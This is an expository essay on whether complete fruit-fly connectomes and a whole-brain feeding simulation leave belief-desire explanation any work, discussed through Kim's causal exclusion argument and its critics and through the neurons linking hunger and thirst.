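# Complete insect connectomes and belief-desire explanation

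## What a belief-desire explanation is and what the fly wiring diagrams contain

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system or brain and the chemical synapses between them. Since 2023, research groups have published four such maps for the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, one of a larva's brain and three of adults. The maps bear on an old problem in the philosophy of mind. People explain one another's actions, and many of the things animals do, by what the agent believes and wants. Philosophers disagree about what would become of such explanations if somebody knew the whole mechanism that produces the behavior. Nobody knows this for a human brain, which has 86 billion neurons. The maps record much of the mechanism for the fly, so philosophers can now argue about particular acts of a real animal instead of imagined cases.

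Feeding is a very simple example. A hungry fly touches a drop of sugar water with the tip of its mouthparts and extends its proboscis, the jointed tube through which it drinks. One explanation is that the fly wanted food, detected sugar, and so reached for it. Another is that sugar activated taste neurons at the tip of the proboscis, these neurons carried the signal into the suboesophageal zone at the bottom of the brain, neurons there excited motor neurons, and the motor neurons contracted the muscles that push the proboscis out.

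Anatomy supports both the sensory and motor parts of the neural account. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped the brain of one female fly and found that the taste neurons send their fibres into the suboesophageal zone, where most of the 106 motor neurons of the head also have branches. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026), which presents a map of another female, identifies both the taste neurons of the proboscis tip and the motor neurons of the proboscis. This evidence doesn't make the belief-desire account wrong, because it takes a separate argument to show that two accounts of the same movement compete.

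### Beliefs, desires and plain rules

The account in terms of wanting and detecting is a belief-desire explanation, which cites a belief and a desire that together make an act sensible. A belief is a state that represents something as being so, for instance that there is sugar here. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, beliefs represent facts or propositions and aim at the truth, so they can be false. A desire is a state that sets an end and moves its owner to act for it. It can be unsatisfied but not false. Philosophers also call this kind of explanation intentional, meaning that the states are about something, not that the act is done on purpose. These definitions don't include language or consciousness, though some philosophers hold that belief requires one or the other.

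The account in terms of neurons is mechanistic. It explains a behaviour by describing the parts that produce it, what those parts do and how they are organised.

A bare stimulus-response rule is simpler than either: if sugar touches the mouthparts, the fly extends its proboscis. This rule fails for a fly that has just eaten, but adding the condition that the fly is hungry fixes it. Beliefs and desires differ from such a rule in that they can be recombined. Suppose an animal can register ten situations and have ten needs. A list of rules may need a separate entry for each of the hundred pairings. An animal that has separate states for situations and needs, and a general way of combining them, needs only twenty states and can act sensibly on a pairing it has never met. It should also behave in ways that a rule tied to the present stimulus does not predict. It should make characteristic mistakes,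 such as searching where it last found food after somebody has taken the food away, and it should try a different movement towards the same end if an obstacle blocks the usual route.

By that standard, proboscis extension is a weak candidate. It involves one need, one signal and one movement, and the repaired rule covers them. It is useful mainly as a baseline for harder cases, such as a fly that steers towards a direction it is not facing. Even simple devices can have separate states for "how things are" and "what to aim at". Few people think a thermostat has desires, although one part of it registers the temperature and another holds the set point.

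Researchers disagree about how much more an insect has. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Invertebrate Minds*, argues that navigating insects and spiders have beliefs, desires and plans, and that their basic psychology resembles that of humans. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, finds that case unconvincing, partly because honeybees do not seem to him to meet the generality constraint. This constraint requires that a creature that can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G.

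### From taste neuron to muscle

A neuron is a cell with long branching fibres that receives signals from some cells and sends signals to others. At a chemical synapse, one neuron releases a small molecule, called a transmitter, onto another. Making the receiving neuron more likely to become active is called excitation, and making it less likely is called inhibition. In a fly, one release site usually faces several receiving neurons. Each pair of sending and receiving points counts as one synapse in the adult maps, which is partly why their totals run to many millions.

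Sensory neurons carry signals in from the body, and motor neurons carry signals out to muscles. Most neurons in the adult female brain lie between these two groups. Dorkenwald and colleagues found that 85 per cent of the brain's neurons make all their synapses inside it. Descending neurons have their cell bodies in the brain and send a fibre through the neck into the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings. There are only about 1,300 descending neurons, compared with some 140,000 neurons in the brain. The motor neurons of the proboscis are in the head, so the fly can feed on a drop of sugar without using descending neurons, but it needs them to walk to the drop.

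### How researchers make a connectome

To make a wiring diagram, researchers start with a preserved brain in a block of resin. For the two adult females, they cut the block into sections 40 to 45 nanometres thick, about a two-thousandth of the width of a human hair, and photographed each section in an electron microscope at four nanometres per pixel. The brain and nerve cord of the second female came to 7,010 sections. For the male, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, used an ion beam to shave the block away eight nanometres at a time and a microscope to image each new surface. This took seven machines 13 months. The images need to be this fine because the gap at a synapse is only 10 to 20 nanometres wide.

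Software aligns the images into a single volume, and neural networks then trace each cell through it. Januszewski and Jain (2026) explain in *A connectomics milestone* that the flood-filling networks used to trace the male start from one pixel and find all the others that belong to the same object. Automated tracing sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two neurons into one. People have to find and repair these errors, and this proofreading is the slow part. It took around 33 person-years for the first adult female brain, 38.6 for the female brain and cord, and 44 for the male. Dorkenwald and colleagues proofread 826 finished neurons again to see how much error remained. The old and new shapes agreed at 99.2 per cent by volume, on a score that penalises both missing and surplus pieces.

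Other networks mark the synapses, but less reliably. In the female brain and cord, 87 per cent of the synapses the network marked were real, and it found 78 per cent of the real ones. Analysts therefore often ignore a link between two neurons unless it has several synapses, because chance errors rarely create several false synapses between the same two neurons. Dorkenwald and colleagues used a threshold of five synapses.

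Another network uses the appearance of a neuron's release sites to predict which transmitter it uses. For the first female brain, the options were acetylcholine, GABA, glutamate, dopamine, serotonin and octopamine. Dorkenwald and colleagues combine the predictions across a neuron's synapses and assign it one transmitter, though they acknowledge that some fly neurons release more than one. They then apply the rule of thumb that acetylcholine excites while GABA and glutamate inhibit. The plus and minus signs on the wiring diagram are therefore inferred from the photographs in two steps.

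### The four maps and their numbers

The larval map came first, in March 2023, and its makers traced the neurons by hand with the help of software. *The connectome of an insect brain*, by Winding, Pedigo and colleagues, reports 3,016 neurons, of which 480 carry signals into the brain and 2,536 belong to it, with about 548,000 synaptic sites. A map of the adult female brain followed in October 2024. It contains 139,255 neurons and is often called FlyWire, after the online community that proofread it.

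*Nature* published the connectome of the female fly's brain and nerve cord, or BANC, on 8 June 2026. Rachel Wilson, one of its makers, told The Transmitter, in *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior*, that earlier connectomes were "kind of a brain in a vat". BANC links the wiring to the muscles, glands and sense organs it serves. *Distributed control circuits* uses BANC to estimate, from synapse counts alone, how far activity in one neuron would spread to another. The strongest influences on motor neurons generally come from sensory neurons in the same part of the body, while the regions for learning and navigation have weaker and more diffuse effects. If the fly has anything like a desire for sugar, that desire may well act by adjusting a local loop that could run without it. The estimate doesn't account for which synapses excite and which inhibit, and according to the paper,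 such scores cannot replace experiments.

Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the wiring diagram of the male fly's central nervous system in *Cell* on 3 September 2026. Their paper, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, compares it with the female brain. The published abstract gives 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, while the October 2025 preprint gave 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types.

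| Map | Published | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larval brain (Winding and colleagues) | March 2023 | 3,016 | about 548,000 sites, 75% of them linked to a neuron |
| Adult female brain, FlyWire (Dorkenwald and colleagues) | October 2024 | 139,255 | about 130 million detected, 54.5 million between proofread neurons |
| Adult female brain and cord, BANC (*Distributed control circuits*) | June 2026 | 155,916 proofread at least roughly, about 160,000 expected | both partners identified for 18% of those detected |
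| Adult male brain and cord (Berg and colleagues, preprint) | September 2026 | about 166,700 | 312 million detected, both partners known for 40.1% |

Published synapse figures are hard to compare because similar names refer to different counts. Januszewski and Jain credit the male map with 125 million synaptic connections, meaning synapses whose sender and receiver are both known, which is 40.1 per cent of the 312 million detected sites. In the FlyWire paper, a "connection" is all the synapses from one neuron to another, and there are about 2.7 million connections with five synapses or more. The 25.6 million linked pairs in the male preprint average just under five synapses each, so they must include many that fall below FlyWire's threshold, and the nearly tenfold difference between the totals doesn't mean that the male brain has ten times as many connections. The number of neurons also depends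 on the version of the map. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* used an earlier snapshot of the FlyWire female brain, with 127,978 neurons, from before the proofreaders had finished the optic lobes.

### What "complete" covers

The word "complete" describes the cells more accurately than the contacts between them. In the male, 98.9 per cent of the neuronal nuclei that the software found belong to a proofread neuron. BANC lacks the roughly 9,390 neurons of the lamina, the outermost layer of the visual system, but includes nearly all the others. In FlyWire, 93.7 per cent of sending sites but only 44.7 per cent of receiving sites are on a traced neuron, because most receiving sites lie on thin twigs that the proofreaders did not systematically attach.

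This loss rarely hides a strong connection, but it can hide a weak one. If each synapse had an independent 45 per cent chance of landing on a traced twig, a connection of ten synapses would be missed entirely about three times in a thousand, and Dorkenwald and colleagues report detecting nearly all connections of more than nine synapses. The map is therefore good evidence that a strong pathway exists but poorer evidence that no pathway does, which matters to anyone arguing that a fly's hunger has no route to some action.

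The maps also show no electrical synapses and do not determine the effects of neuromodulators, the chemicals through which hunger and arousal change how a circuit responds. Researchers have to estimate the strength of a connection from its number of synapses, yet Dorkenwald and colleagues note that an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one. The maps also lack ion channels and receptors, so they do not determine how much input a neuron needs before it responds. They include no muscles and few glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Each map records one animal's wiring at one moment, without activity. *Disentangling how the brain is wired* (Sprecher, 2024) points out that nervous systems change with development, ageing, experience and the animal's state. Wiring also does not reliably predict which neurons drive which, and The Transmitter reports that researchers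 have documented mismatches in fruit flies and roundworms.

### Redundant, complementary or newly testable

The review *Connectomes* cautiously compares the brain to a microprocessor, which nobody could reverse-engineer without its wiring diagram. The comparison implies that explaining the brain requires a wiring diagram, but leaves open what else it requires. If experiments filled the gaps and neuroscientists had a full mechanistic explanation of some act, philosophers could take any of three positions on the belief-desire explanation of the same act.

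They could call the belief-desire explanation redundant, since the neurons already account for the movement of the proboscis and hunger is a chemical condition of those neurons. On this view, "the fly wanted sugar" is shorthand that a better-informed observer can drop.

A belief-desire explanation could complement the circuit account by capturing something it leaves out. A fly that extends its proboscis and a fly that walks upwind towards fermenting fruit use different muscles and largely different neurons. But both are after food, so both should become less inclined to act once they have eaten. Two separate circuit diagrams give no obvious reason to expect that. Someone who thinks the belief-desire explanation is redundant can reply that a hunger signal common to both circuits would explain it just as well. The remaining question is whether that signal is an alternative to the desire or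 is the desire itself, described in neural terms.

The remaining verdict is that the wiring makes the belief-desire explanation testable for the first time. Behaviour alone is usually consistent with several accounts of what an animal believes and wants. But if a fly has a desire in the sense defined above, some internal state must encode the goal separately from the present stimulus and be able to influence more than one kind of action. A connectome narrows down where to look for such a state, and genetic tools let experimenters switch the candidate neurons on and off. Repeated failure to find one would count against the belief-desire explanation of the act in question, even if people still found that explanation convenient.

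These verdicts involve two easily confused questions, whether anyone needs the belief-desire explanation and whether it is true. A fly may have a state that functions as a desire even if a neuroscientist with the full circuit can predict every movement of the proboscis without mentioning that state. The explanation would then be true but unnecessary for that prediction. An explanation can also be useful but false. A thermostat has no desires, but someone who says that it wants the room at twenty degrees will predict the heating correctly.

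To call a belief-desire explanation redundant is to say that we don't need it. To conclude that flies have no desires, one must also assume that we should believe only in states that the best explanations cannot do without. Experiments on candidate neurons bear on whether flies have desires, and could show that a fly has one even if no prediction requires it. People who think the two explanations complement each other hold that we need both, but they disagree about what is true of the fly. Some think it really has an inner state that corresponds to the word "want", while others think the word only picks out a pattern in what the fly does.

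## Feeding on sugar and whether a known circuit leaves desire any causal work

Proboscis extension is the act for which neuroscientists come closest to a single working simulation of the whole chain from sense organ to muscle. This makes it a good case for the most direct argument that desire is redundant, which philosophers call the causal exclusion argument. If neural activity is enough to extend the proboscis, a desire for sugar seems to have no causal role. The argument assumes that some physical cause is enough for the movement, and the simulation describes a candidate in unusual detail.

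### A brain model with one free parameter

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an early version of the FlyWire map, with 127,400 neurons, into a computer simulation. They modeled every neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Each unit adds up its inputs as a voltage, which gradually leaks away, and fires a spike (the brief electrical pulse most neurons use to signal) whenever the voltage reaches a threshold.

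Two quantities change over time in each neuron. One is the voltage across its membrane, *v*. The other, *g*, is the input that has recently arrived through its synapses. They obey two equations:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*₀)) / *T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*

*V*₀ is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts. Without input, *g* is zero and the voltage returns to rest under the first equation, with a time constant *T* of 20 milliseconds. Input shifts the level the voltage drifts towards. That input fades under the second equation, with a time constant *τ* of 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, drops back to −52, and cannot respond for the next 2.2 milliseconds.

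When a neuron fires, the value of *g* in every neuron it contacts changes by a fixed weight after a short delay. The size of the weight is the number of synapses between the two cells on the map, multiplied by 0.275 millivolts. Shiu and colleagues made the weight negative for neurons predicted to release GABA or glutamate, following the usual rule that these transmitters inhibit. They counted all other neurons as excitatory, including those that release dopamine or serotonin. By these equations, one spike through 100 excitatory synapses raises a resting neuron's voltage by a little over 4 millivolts. The neuron needs a rise of 7 to fire, so two such spikes in quick succession would be enough.

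The figure of 0.275 millivolts is the model's only free parameter; the other constants come from earlier recordings and models. Shiu and colleagues set it so that sugar neurons firing 100 times a second drove MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the rostrum (the largest segment of the proboscis), to about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. Simulated sugar therefore excites MN9 by roughly the right amount because the model was tuned to do so. The interesting results concern the neurons between the sugar neurons and MN9, which nobody tuned the model to match.

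### Tests against real flies

The wiring matters. With the sugar neurons firing 100 times a second, MN9 responded in every run on the real map. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights, keeping the same overall distribution, MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 networks. However, they had chosen the free parameter to suit the real map, and they don't report choosing it again for the shuffled networks. The comparison therefore shows that the real pathway is special at this setting, but a shuffled network might still work at another.

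In the simulation, a stronger sugar signal activates more neurons, from 45 when the sugar neurons fire 10 times a second to 455 when they fire 200 times a second. Shiu and colleagues stimulated each of the 200 most active neurons alone and found 47 that could make MN9 fire without any help from sugar. These 47 count as sufficient to start feeding in the model. The researchers then turned the sugar neurons back on and silenced the 47 one at a time. Fourteen also count as required, because silencing any one of them cut MN9's firing by at least a fifth at one or more of eight levels of sugar signal.

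Earlier experiments had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger proboscis extension. In the model, all ten respond to sugar and eight can make MN9 fire. Real flies need five of the ten to extend the proboscis to sugar, and the model predicts three of those five.

Shiu and colleagues also ran a less selective test. They bred flies in which red light activates one chosen cell type, and watched whether the rostrum rose. Of 106 cell types, the model predicted that 11 would raise it, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, and 4 did. The model was therefore right for 101 of the 106, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Few of the cell types raise the rostrum, so guessing "no movement" every time would have been right for 92. However, that guess would have missed all 14 types that do raise it, while the model identified 10 of them with only one false alarm.

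Adding bitter input to the simulation suppresses the response to sugar, as biologists already knew bitter taste does in flies. The result for taste neurons with a receptor called Ir94e is more telling. Earlier work had linked these neurons to attraction to weak salt, so anyone reasoning from the fly's supposed liking for salt would have wrongly predicted their effect on feeding. In the model, they inhibit feeding, but not enough to stop a fly that tastes strong sugar. Likewise, activating the Ir94e neurons with light made real flies less likely to extend the proboscis to dilute sucrose but did not stop them taking concentrated sucrose, whereas activating the bitter neurons did.

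Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91 per cent agreed with experiment, or 84 per cent excluding the screen of cell types. Raising or lowering the free parameter by 30 per cent only lowers accuracy to between 85 and 88 per cent. The assumption that glutamate inhibits neurons matters more. If it excites them instead, bitter taste no longer suppresses feeding in the model, and the screen's false-alarm rate rises from 1 to 16 per cent.

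Some failures come from the model's assumption that every neuron stays silent until something drives it. Activating neurons of the Phantom type makes real flies extend the proboscis but has no effect in the model. Phantom appears to inhibit a cell type called Scapula, which appears to inhibit Roundup, which helps to drive MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by quieting Scapula, which lets Roundup fire. In the model Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Usnea, another cell type that the model gets wrong, seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out along with hunger.

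These gaps limit claims about the complete mechanism, but there is little doubt that neural activity can be enough to cause the movement. In the screen, activating a single cell type with red light made a fly raise its rostrum with no sugar in front of it.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, derives the problem from four claims. Closure is the claim that if a physical event, such as the movement of a proboscis, has a cause at a given time, it has a physical cause at that time. Exclusion is the claim that if an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause and simultaneous with it can also be a cause of the event. Kim allows an exception for genuine overdetermination, as when two bullets hit a victim's heart at the same time and either alone would have killed.

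Supervenience is the thesis that an animal's physical state determines its mental state, so two physically identical flies could not differ in what they want. Irreducibility is the thesis that wanting sugar is a different property from any physical one. Many philosophers accept both, because together they are consistent with physics and still give psychology its own subject matter.

Suppose, then, that a fly extended its proboscis because it wanted sugar, meaning that the desire caused the movement. By supervenience, some physical state of the fly, N, was sufficient for that desire. N might be the state of a hungry fly's feeding circuit at the moment of tasting. If the desire, given the taste of sugar, was sufficient for the movement, then N was too. By irreducibility, the desire is distinct from N, so the movement had two simultaneous sufficient causes, and exclusion allows only one. Rejecting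 N as the cause would not help, because closure would still require a physical cause and N is the obvious candidate. It follows that the desire did not cause the movement.

On this argument, wanting and feeding are still reliably correlated, but N is responsible for both. Kim compares such a correlation to the successive shadows of a moving car, none of which produces the next. His own argument is longer because it starts with one mental state causing another, and he has to show that this could happen only if the first caused the physical basis of the second. The fly's case doesn't need that step because the effect, feeding, is already physical.

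Kim concludes that if desires cause anything, closure, exclusion, supervenience and irreducibility cannot all be true. He regards closure and supervenience as commitments that every physicalist shares, and he sees no way to challenge exclusion, so he thinks we should give up irreducibility rather than conclude that desires cause nothing.

### Whether exclusion would remove the neurons too

Kim's exclusion argument is more vulnerable than he allows. Melnyk offers a counterexample in *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, a review with the same title as Kim's book. Drinking five whiskies was enough to make him tipsy, and so was drinking a certain volume of alcohol. These causes differ because whisky isn't pure alcohol, but nobody would say that he became tipsy twice over. In his view, two sufficient causes can coexist if they are closely enough related. Kim says he relies on an ordinary understanding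 of causation, but ordinary people seem to side with Melnyk. In three experiments reported in *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo found that laypeople readily count both a general property and the specific condition that realises it as causes of the same effect.

Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, argues that exclusion proves too much. The firing of a Roundup neuron depends on its molecules just as a desire depends on neurons. If the desire causes nothing because N is already the cause, then Roundup's firing causes nothing because its molecules are the cause, the molecules cause nothing because their atoms are, and so on down. Block notes that physicists have not settled whether there is a lowest level. If there isn't one, exclusion implies that nothing ever causes anything. He imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that it is an open question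 whether cancer kills people until physicists settle the matter. Block rejects exclusion because that is not an open question.

This is awkward for anyone who hopes to use exclusion to replace psychology with neuroscience, because exclusion would count against "Roundup excited MN9" as much as against "the fly wanted sugar".

Kim's answer, which Block quotes at length, is that some properties of wholes are arrangements of their parts. Being water is being made of H₂O molecules, so water cannot lose its causal powers to H₂O. A neuron's firing would likewise be a certain arrangement of membrane, channels and ions, so no lower-level cause would compete with it. A desire that differs from every physical state could still lose its causal powers to the physical states beneath it. *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation* (Kim 2003) reformulates the whole argument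 in reply to Block.

Block doubts that the identities are available. Diamond and glass are both rigid, and the same laws of motion hold for both while they stay rigid, but their molecular structures are quite different, so rigidity cannot be identical with both structures. Kim usually responds by splitting such a property in two, into the rigidity of diamond and the rigidity of glass, but Block sees no justification for splitting a property that figures in a single law. *Kim's toppling house of cards* discusses a different kind of objection from Noordhof, who argues that the parts and their arrangement would still pre-empt the property they make up. Holubenko, however, argues that none of Block's objections resolves the contradictions that Kim exposed.

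Kim's answer may well preserve the neuron's causal role by identifying the neuron's activity with something physical, but a defender of desire can try to identify desire with something physical too.

### Desire as the neural state itself

Kim himself recommends reducing beliefs and desires, though he thinks the felt qualities of experience can't be reduced. A philosopher first defines the mental state by its typical causes and effects, and a scientist then looks for the state that fills this role in a given kind of animal. For example, wanting sugar might be defined as a state that is caused by lack of food and makes a fly extend its proboscis when it tastes sugar. If state N fills that role in the fly, then this fly's wanting sugar on this occasion is N and has all of N's causal powers, so the desire and N are not competing causes.

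Melnyk finds it unclear how this restores the power of desire as such. Even if this fly's desire moved the proboscis, it may have done so only because it was a certain neural state, not because it was a desire. Kim had already answered that a mental kind defined by its role is "causally heterogeneous" rather than powerless, because different physical states fill the role in different animals. Melnyk says he doesn't understand that remark well enough to assess it. Block reads Kim as holding that a word such as "thought" refers only to physical properties, which do the causing. On that reading, "the fly wanted sugar" can be a true causal statement even if no science would need the category of wanting.

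The definition used for the fly also seems too easy to satisfy, because the rule "extend the proboscis if hungry and touching sugar" would meet it. A stricter definition would require the recombination that distinguishes desires from such rules.

### Causes that fit their effects

On another reply, desires are distinct from neural states but don't compete with them. The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including what the effect depends on and leaving out what it doesn't. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) explains the idea with Yablo's example of Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck only at red targets. When Sophie pecks at a scarlet target, its being red explains the peck better than its being scarlet, because she would have pecked at crimson as well. The desire is supposed to relate to the exact neural state as red relates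 to scarlet, because the fly would still have wanted sugar and fed if slightly different neurons had been active.

List and Menzies turned this into a definition. A property makes a difference to an effect if, in relevantly similar situations, the effect occurs when the property is present and does not occur when it is absent. Redness meets this test but scarlet does not, because without scarlet there might have been crimson, and Sophie would still have pecked. List and Menzies (2008) argue in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* that, on this account, whether exclusion holds depends on the facts of each case. One version of exclusion even favours the higher-level cause. When an effect would survive small changes in how a mental state is realised, the mental state is the difference-maker and the exact neural state is not.

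Critics doubt that wanting is related to neurons as red is to scarlet. According to *Crimson brain, red mind*, specific versions of a general property must exclude one another, as scarlet excludes crimson, but the physical states that underlie a mental state need not. *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021) finds two problems in their definition of causation but keeps the basic idea, proposing a version closer to Yablo's in which psychology can still have its own causes.

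Yablo (2001), in *Superproportionality and mind-body relations*, points out a different danger, that if surplus neural detail disqualifies a cause, surplus facts about the outside world might too. A desire for sugar is about something outside the fly, but the muscles respond only to what happens inside it. The light experiments illustrate the problem, since the proboscis came out with no sugar present. Yablo answers that this reasoning perverts proportionality and, if applied consistently, would abolish every causal relation.

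James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation appears to offer a more practical defence. Roughly, one thing causes another if somebody could change the second by changing the first, without also affecting the second by a separate route. Experimenters can change a fly's response to sugar by starving or feeding it, which looks like evidence that its desire is a cause.

Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, argues that the theory implies the opposite. Nobody can change what a fly wants without changing its physical state, because the desire supervenes on that state. The physical state is itself a cause of the movement, so every manipulation of the desire also affects the proboscis by a separate route, which the definition rules out. Supervenience also makes it impossible to block that route by holding the physical state constant while changing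 the desire. Baumgartner claims that this argument needs weaker premises than the traditional one. Gebharter reaches a similar result for causal Bayes nets, which represent causes mathematically as networks of probabilities. In that framework, the exclusion argument needs neither closure nor a ban on overdetermination.

Woodward suggested relaxing the definition for cases like this. Baumgartner objects that the relaxed version either does not apply to them or makes the causal claims meaningless. His *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, however, reports that other revisions do let irreducible mental states be causes. His objection seems right in that the starvation experiment cannot decide the metaphysical question, because it changes the fly's desire and its neurons together. The result would be the same whether the desire acts alongside the neural state,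 is identical with it, or does nothing.

### One neuron or the whole pathway

Philosophers usually discuss proportionality using imaginary cases. With the sugar model, we can ask which variable makes the difference in an actual circuit, because Shiu and colleagues silenced the model's most active neurons one by one at several strengths of sugar signal.

Silencing a single neuron generally had its largest effect when the signal was weak. When the signal was strong, other routes to MN9 compensated for more of the loss. "Roundup fired" is therefore a reasonable explanation of why MN9 responded to faint sugar, but a worse one for strong sugar, because MN9 might then have responded without Roundup. The better explanation for strong sugar is that the pathway as a whole excited MN9 enough. Many sets of active neurons would have done that, just as many shades of red would have made Sophie peck.

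This also bears on Kim's reason for refusing to treat desire and neural state as two sufficient causes of the same act. He argued that if the neural cause had been absent, the desire would have had to move the body by itself, which would violate closure. Block replies that in the nearest alternative, a slightly different physical cause may produce the same act. If Cain and Abel had eaten different food for ten years, for example, Cain's strangling of Abel would have involved different molecules, but Abel would still have died. The strongly driven sugar pathway is similar, because if one neuron is removed, the remaining ones still excite MN9 and the desire doesn't have to act without a physical cause.

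How much one neuron matters also depends on the effect in question. If losing a neuron lowers MN9's firing rate by a quarter, that may not change whether the fly drinks. Shiu and colleagues did not know exactly how MN9's firing rate relates to whether the fly lifts its rostrum, and assumed only that more firing makes lifting more likely.

So proportionality favours a coarser cause than the single neuron, at least when the sugar is strong, but that cause need not be a desire. "The pathway delivered enough excitation" is still a statement about neurons and needs no psychological vocabulary. The simulation is also evidence against identifying this state with wanting. Only taste varies in the model. Its hunger is fixed, so it behaves like a fly that is always ready to eat. The cause that best fits MN9's firing is therefore that the sugar neurons were active enough, which resembles detecting sugar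 more than wanting it.

When Shiu and colleagues adjusted the simulated sugar and water signals to excite MN9 equally, sugar activated 377 neurons and water activated 391, with 250 responding to both. Silencing the sugar neurons in thirsty flies made them less likely to extend the proboscis to water, so the two tastes share part of a pathway in real flies too. Activity in this shared pathway cannot be a desire for sugar in particular, since it also occurs when a thirsty fly meets water. If the fly has a desire specifically for sugar, it must lie partly outside the shared pathway, perhaps where hunger adjusts the sugar-sensing neurons.

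### What the wiring diagram adds to the argument

Almost nothing in Kim's argument depends on knowing the circuit. Closure requires only that a physical cause exist, whether or not anybody can name it, so Kim could make the argument with fictional neurophysiology. The success of a model built only from neurons is consistent with closure, but so would be the results of a much less successful model, because everybody would blame its errors on missing biology. Exclusion is a general principle about causes, and counting synapses cannot confirm it. Supervenience concerns what would be true of two physically identical flies, so a map of one fly cannot test it.

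Research on the circuit could, however, undermine irreducibility. If experimenters found a state in the fly that met a suitably demanding definition of desire, they would have completed the second step of Kim's reduction, and the case for treating the desire as an extra cause would be weaker. If the connectome affects the exclusion argument at all, it supports a causal role for desire, by guiding the search for such a state.

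The connectome matters more to whether an explanation needs to mention the desire than to whether the desire causes anything. A state is causally redundant if it does nothing, and explanatorily redundant if an explanation loses nothing by leaving it out. A falling barometer does not cause the storm but is worth citing in a forecast, while a desire that is identical with a neural state causes movement even if nobody needs to mention it. Kim links the two kinds of redundancy, and *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes his view that an event can have at most one complete and independent causal explanation. This view does not threaten a desire that is identical with the neural state, because the explanation citing the desire and the one citing the neural state would not be independent.

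For proboscis extension, the circuit model predicts things that the belief-desire explanation does not, such as which cell types will lift the rostrum and that the Ir94e neurons will restrain feeding. The belief-desire explanation has one clear advantage over the current model, whose simulated fly cannot be full. It leads people to expect that a fly that has just eaten will ignore the drop. But the plain rule with its condition about hunger predicts the same refusal. The belief-desire explanation is probably dispensable for this act because the act is so simple, not because the neurons have taken over the desire's causal work.

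## Hunger, thirst and arousal, which the wiring diagram does not fix

A starved fly extends its proboscis to sugar too dilute for a fed fly to respond to, and a thirsty fly drinks water that it would refuse after a drink. Neither change requires new wiring. The feeding simulation cannot reproduce these changes because its hunger never varies, so its results leave open whether anything outside the sugar pathway counts as a desire. Hunger and thirst are the obvious candidates, since they arise inside the body and change how the fly responds to the same drop.

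Biologists call hunger, thirst and arousal internal states. According to Inagaki's *Neuronal Mechanism of State Control in Drosophila Melanogaster* (2014), a typical state affects several senses and behaviours at once, has different effects as the need grows, and can outlast the need. A desire could have all these features, but so could several unrelated chemical adjustments with a common trigger. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing how the fly produces the changes.

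### Four neurons between eating and drinking

Jourjine, Mullaney and colleagues (2016), in *Coupled Sensing of Hunger and Thirst Signals Balances Sugar and Water Consumption*, found four neurons that respond to both hunger and thirst, and found them in two searches. In one search, they used heat to activate different groups of neurons in well-fed flies from about 600 genetic lines. Each fly had 30 minutes with a sugar solution dyed blue, and the blue in its abdomen showed how much it had eaten. Flies from four lines ate much more. In the line that ate the most, the researchers traced the effect to the four neurons, which are in the suboesophageal zone (SEZ), where the taste neurons end.

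In the other search, which was about water, Jourjine and colleagues suppressed 94 genes for ion channels and peptide receptors, one at a time, and looked for flies that drank abnormal amounts. Flies with less of a channel called Nanchung drank almost twice as much as controls. The channel affected drinking through the same four neurons. Jourjine and colleagues named them interoceptive SEZ neurons, or ISNs, because the cells sense the condition of the body.

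When nutrients run low, gland cells release adipokinetic hormone (AKH) into the fly's blood, and the hormone activates the ISNs. The ISNs of dissected brains responded to AKH even after a toxin had stopped neurons from firing spikes, so the hormone acts on them directly. Insulin, which signals that nutrients are plentiful, weakens that response only indirectly, through other neurons. In living flies, the ISNs were more active after starvation than after feeding, but not in flies without the AKH receptor.

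Thirst affects the same cells through the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood, or osmolality. Six to eight hours in dry air raised osmolality by an average of 55 milliosmoles per kilogram, and drinking returned it to normal within five minutes. The ISNs become less active when osmolality is high and more active when it is low. High osmolality also cut their response to AKH by an average of 70 per cent, so thirst weakens the hunger signal inside the cells that receive it.

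When Jourjine and colleagues activated only the ISNs, flies drank sugar solution avidly and took much less water. When they blocked the ISNs' output, sugar intake fell by an average of 44 per cent and water intake almost doubled. Suppressing either Nanchung or the AKH receptor in these four cells also made flies take less sugar and more water. The two needs compete in unmanipulated flies too. After two hours without food, thirsty flies took less sugar than flies that had had enough water.

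These experiments separate wanting from needing. A well-fed fly with active ISNs eats eagerly although it doesn't need food. A fly whose ISNs cannot detect AKH eats less sugar, although the hormone still reaches the rest of its body. A desire should be separable from a need, since people can want food they don't need. The ISNs also did not respond when the researchers put sugar, water or a bitter substance on the proboscis. Their activity therefore reflects the fly's condition rather than the present stimulus, which a desire also requires.

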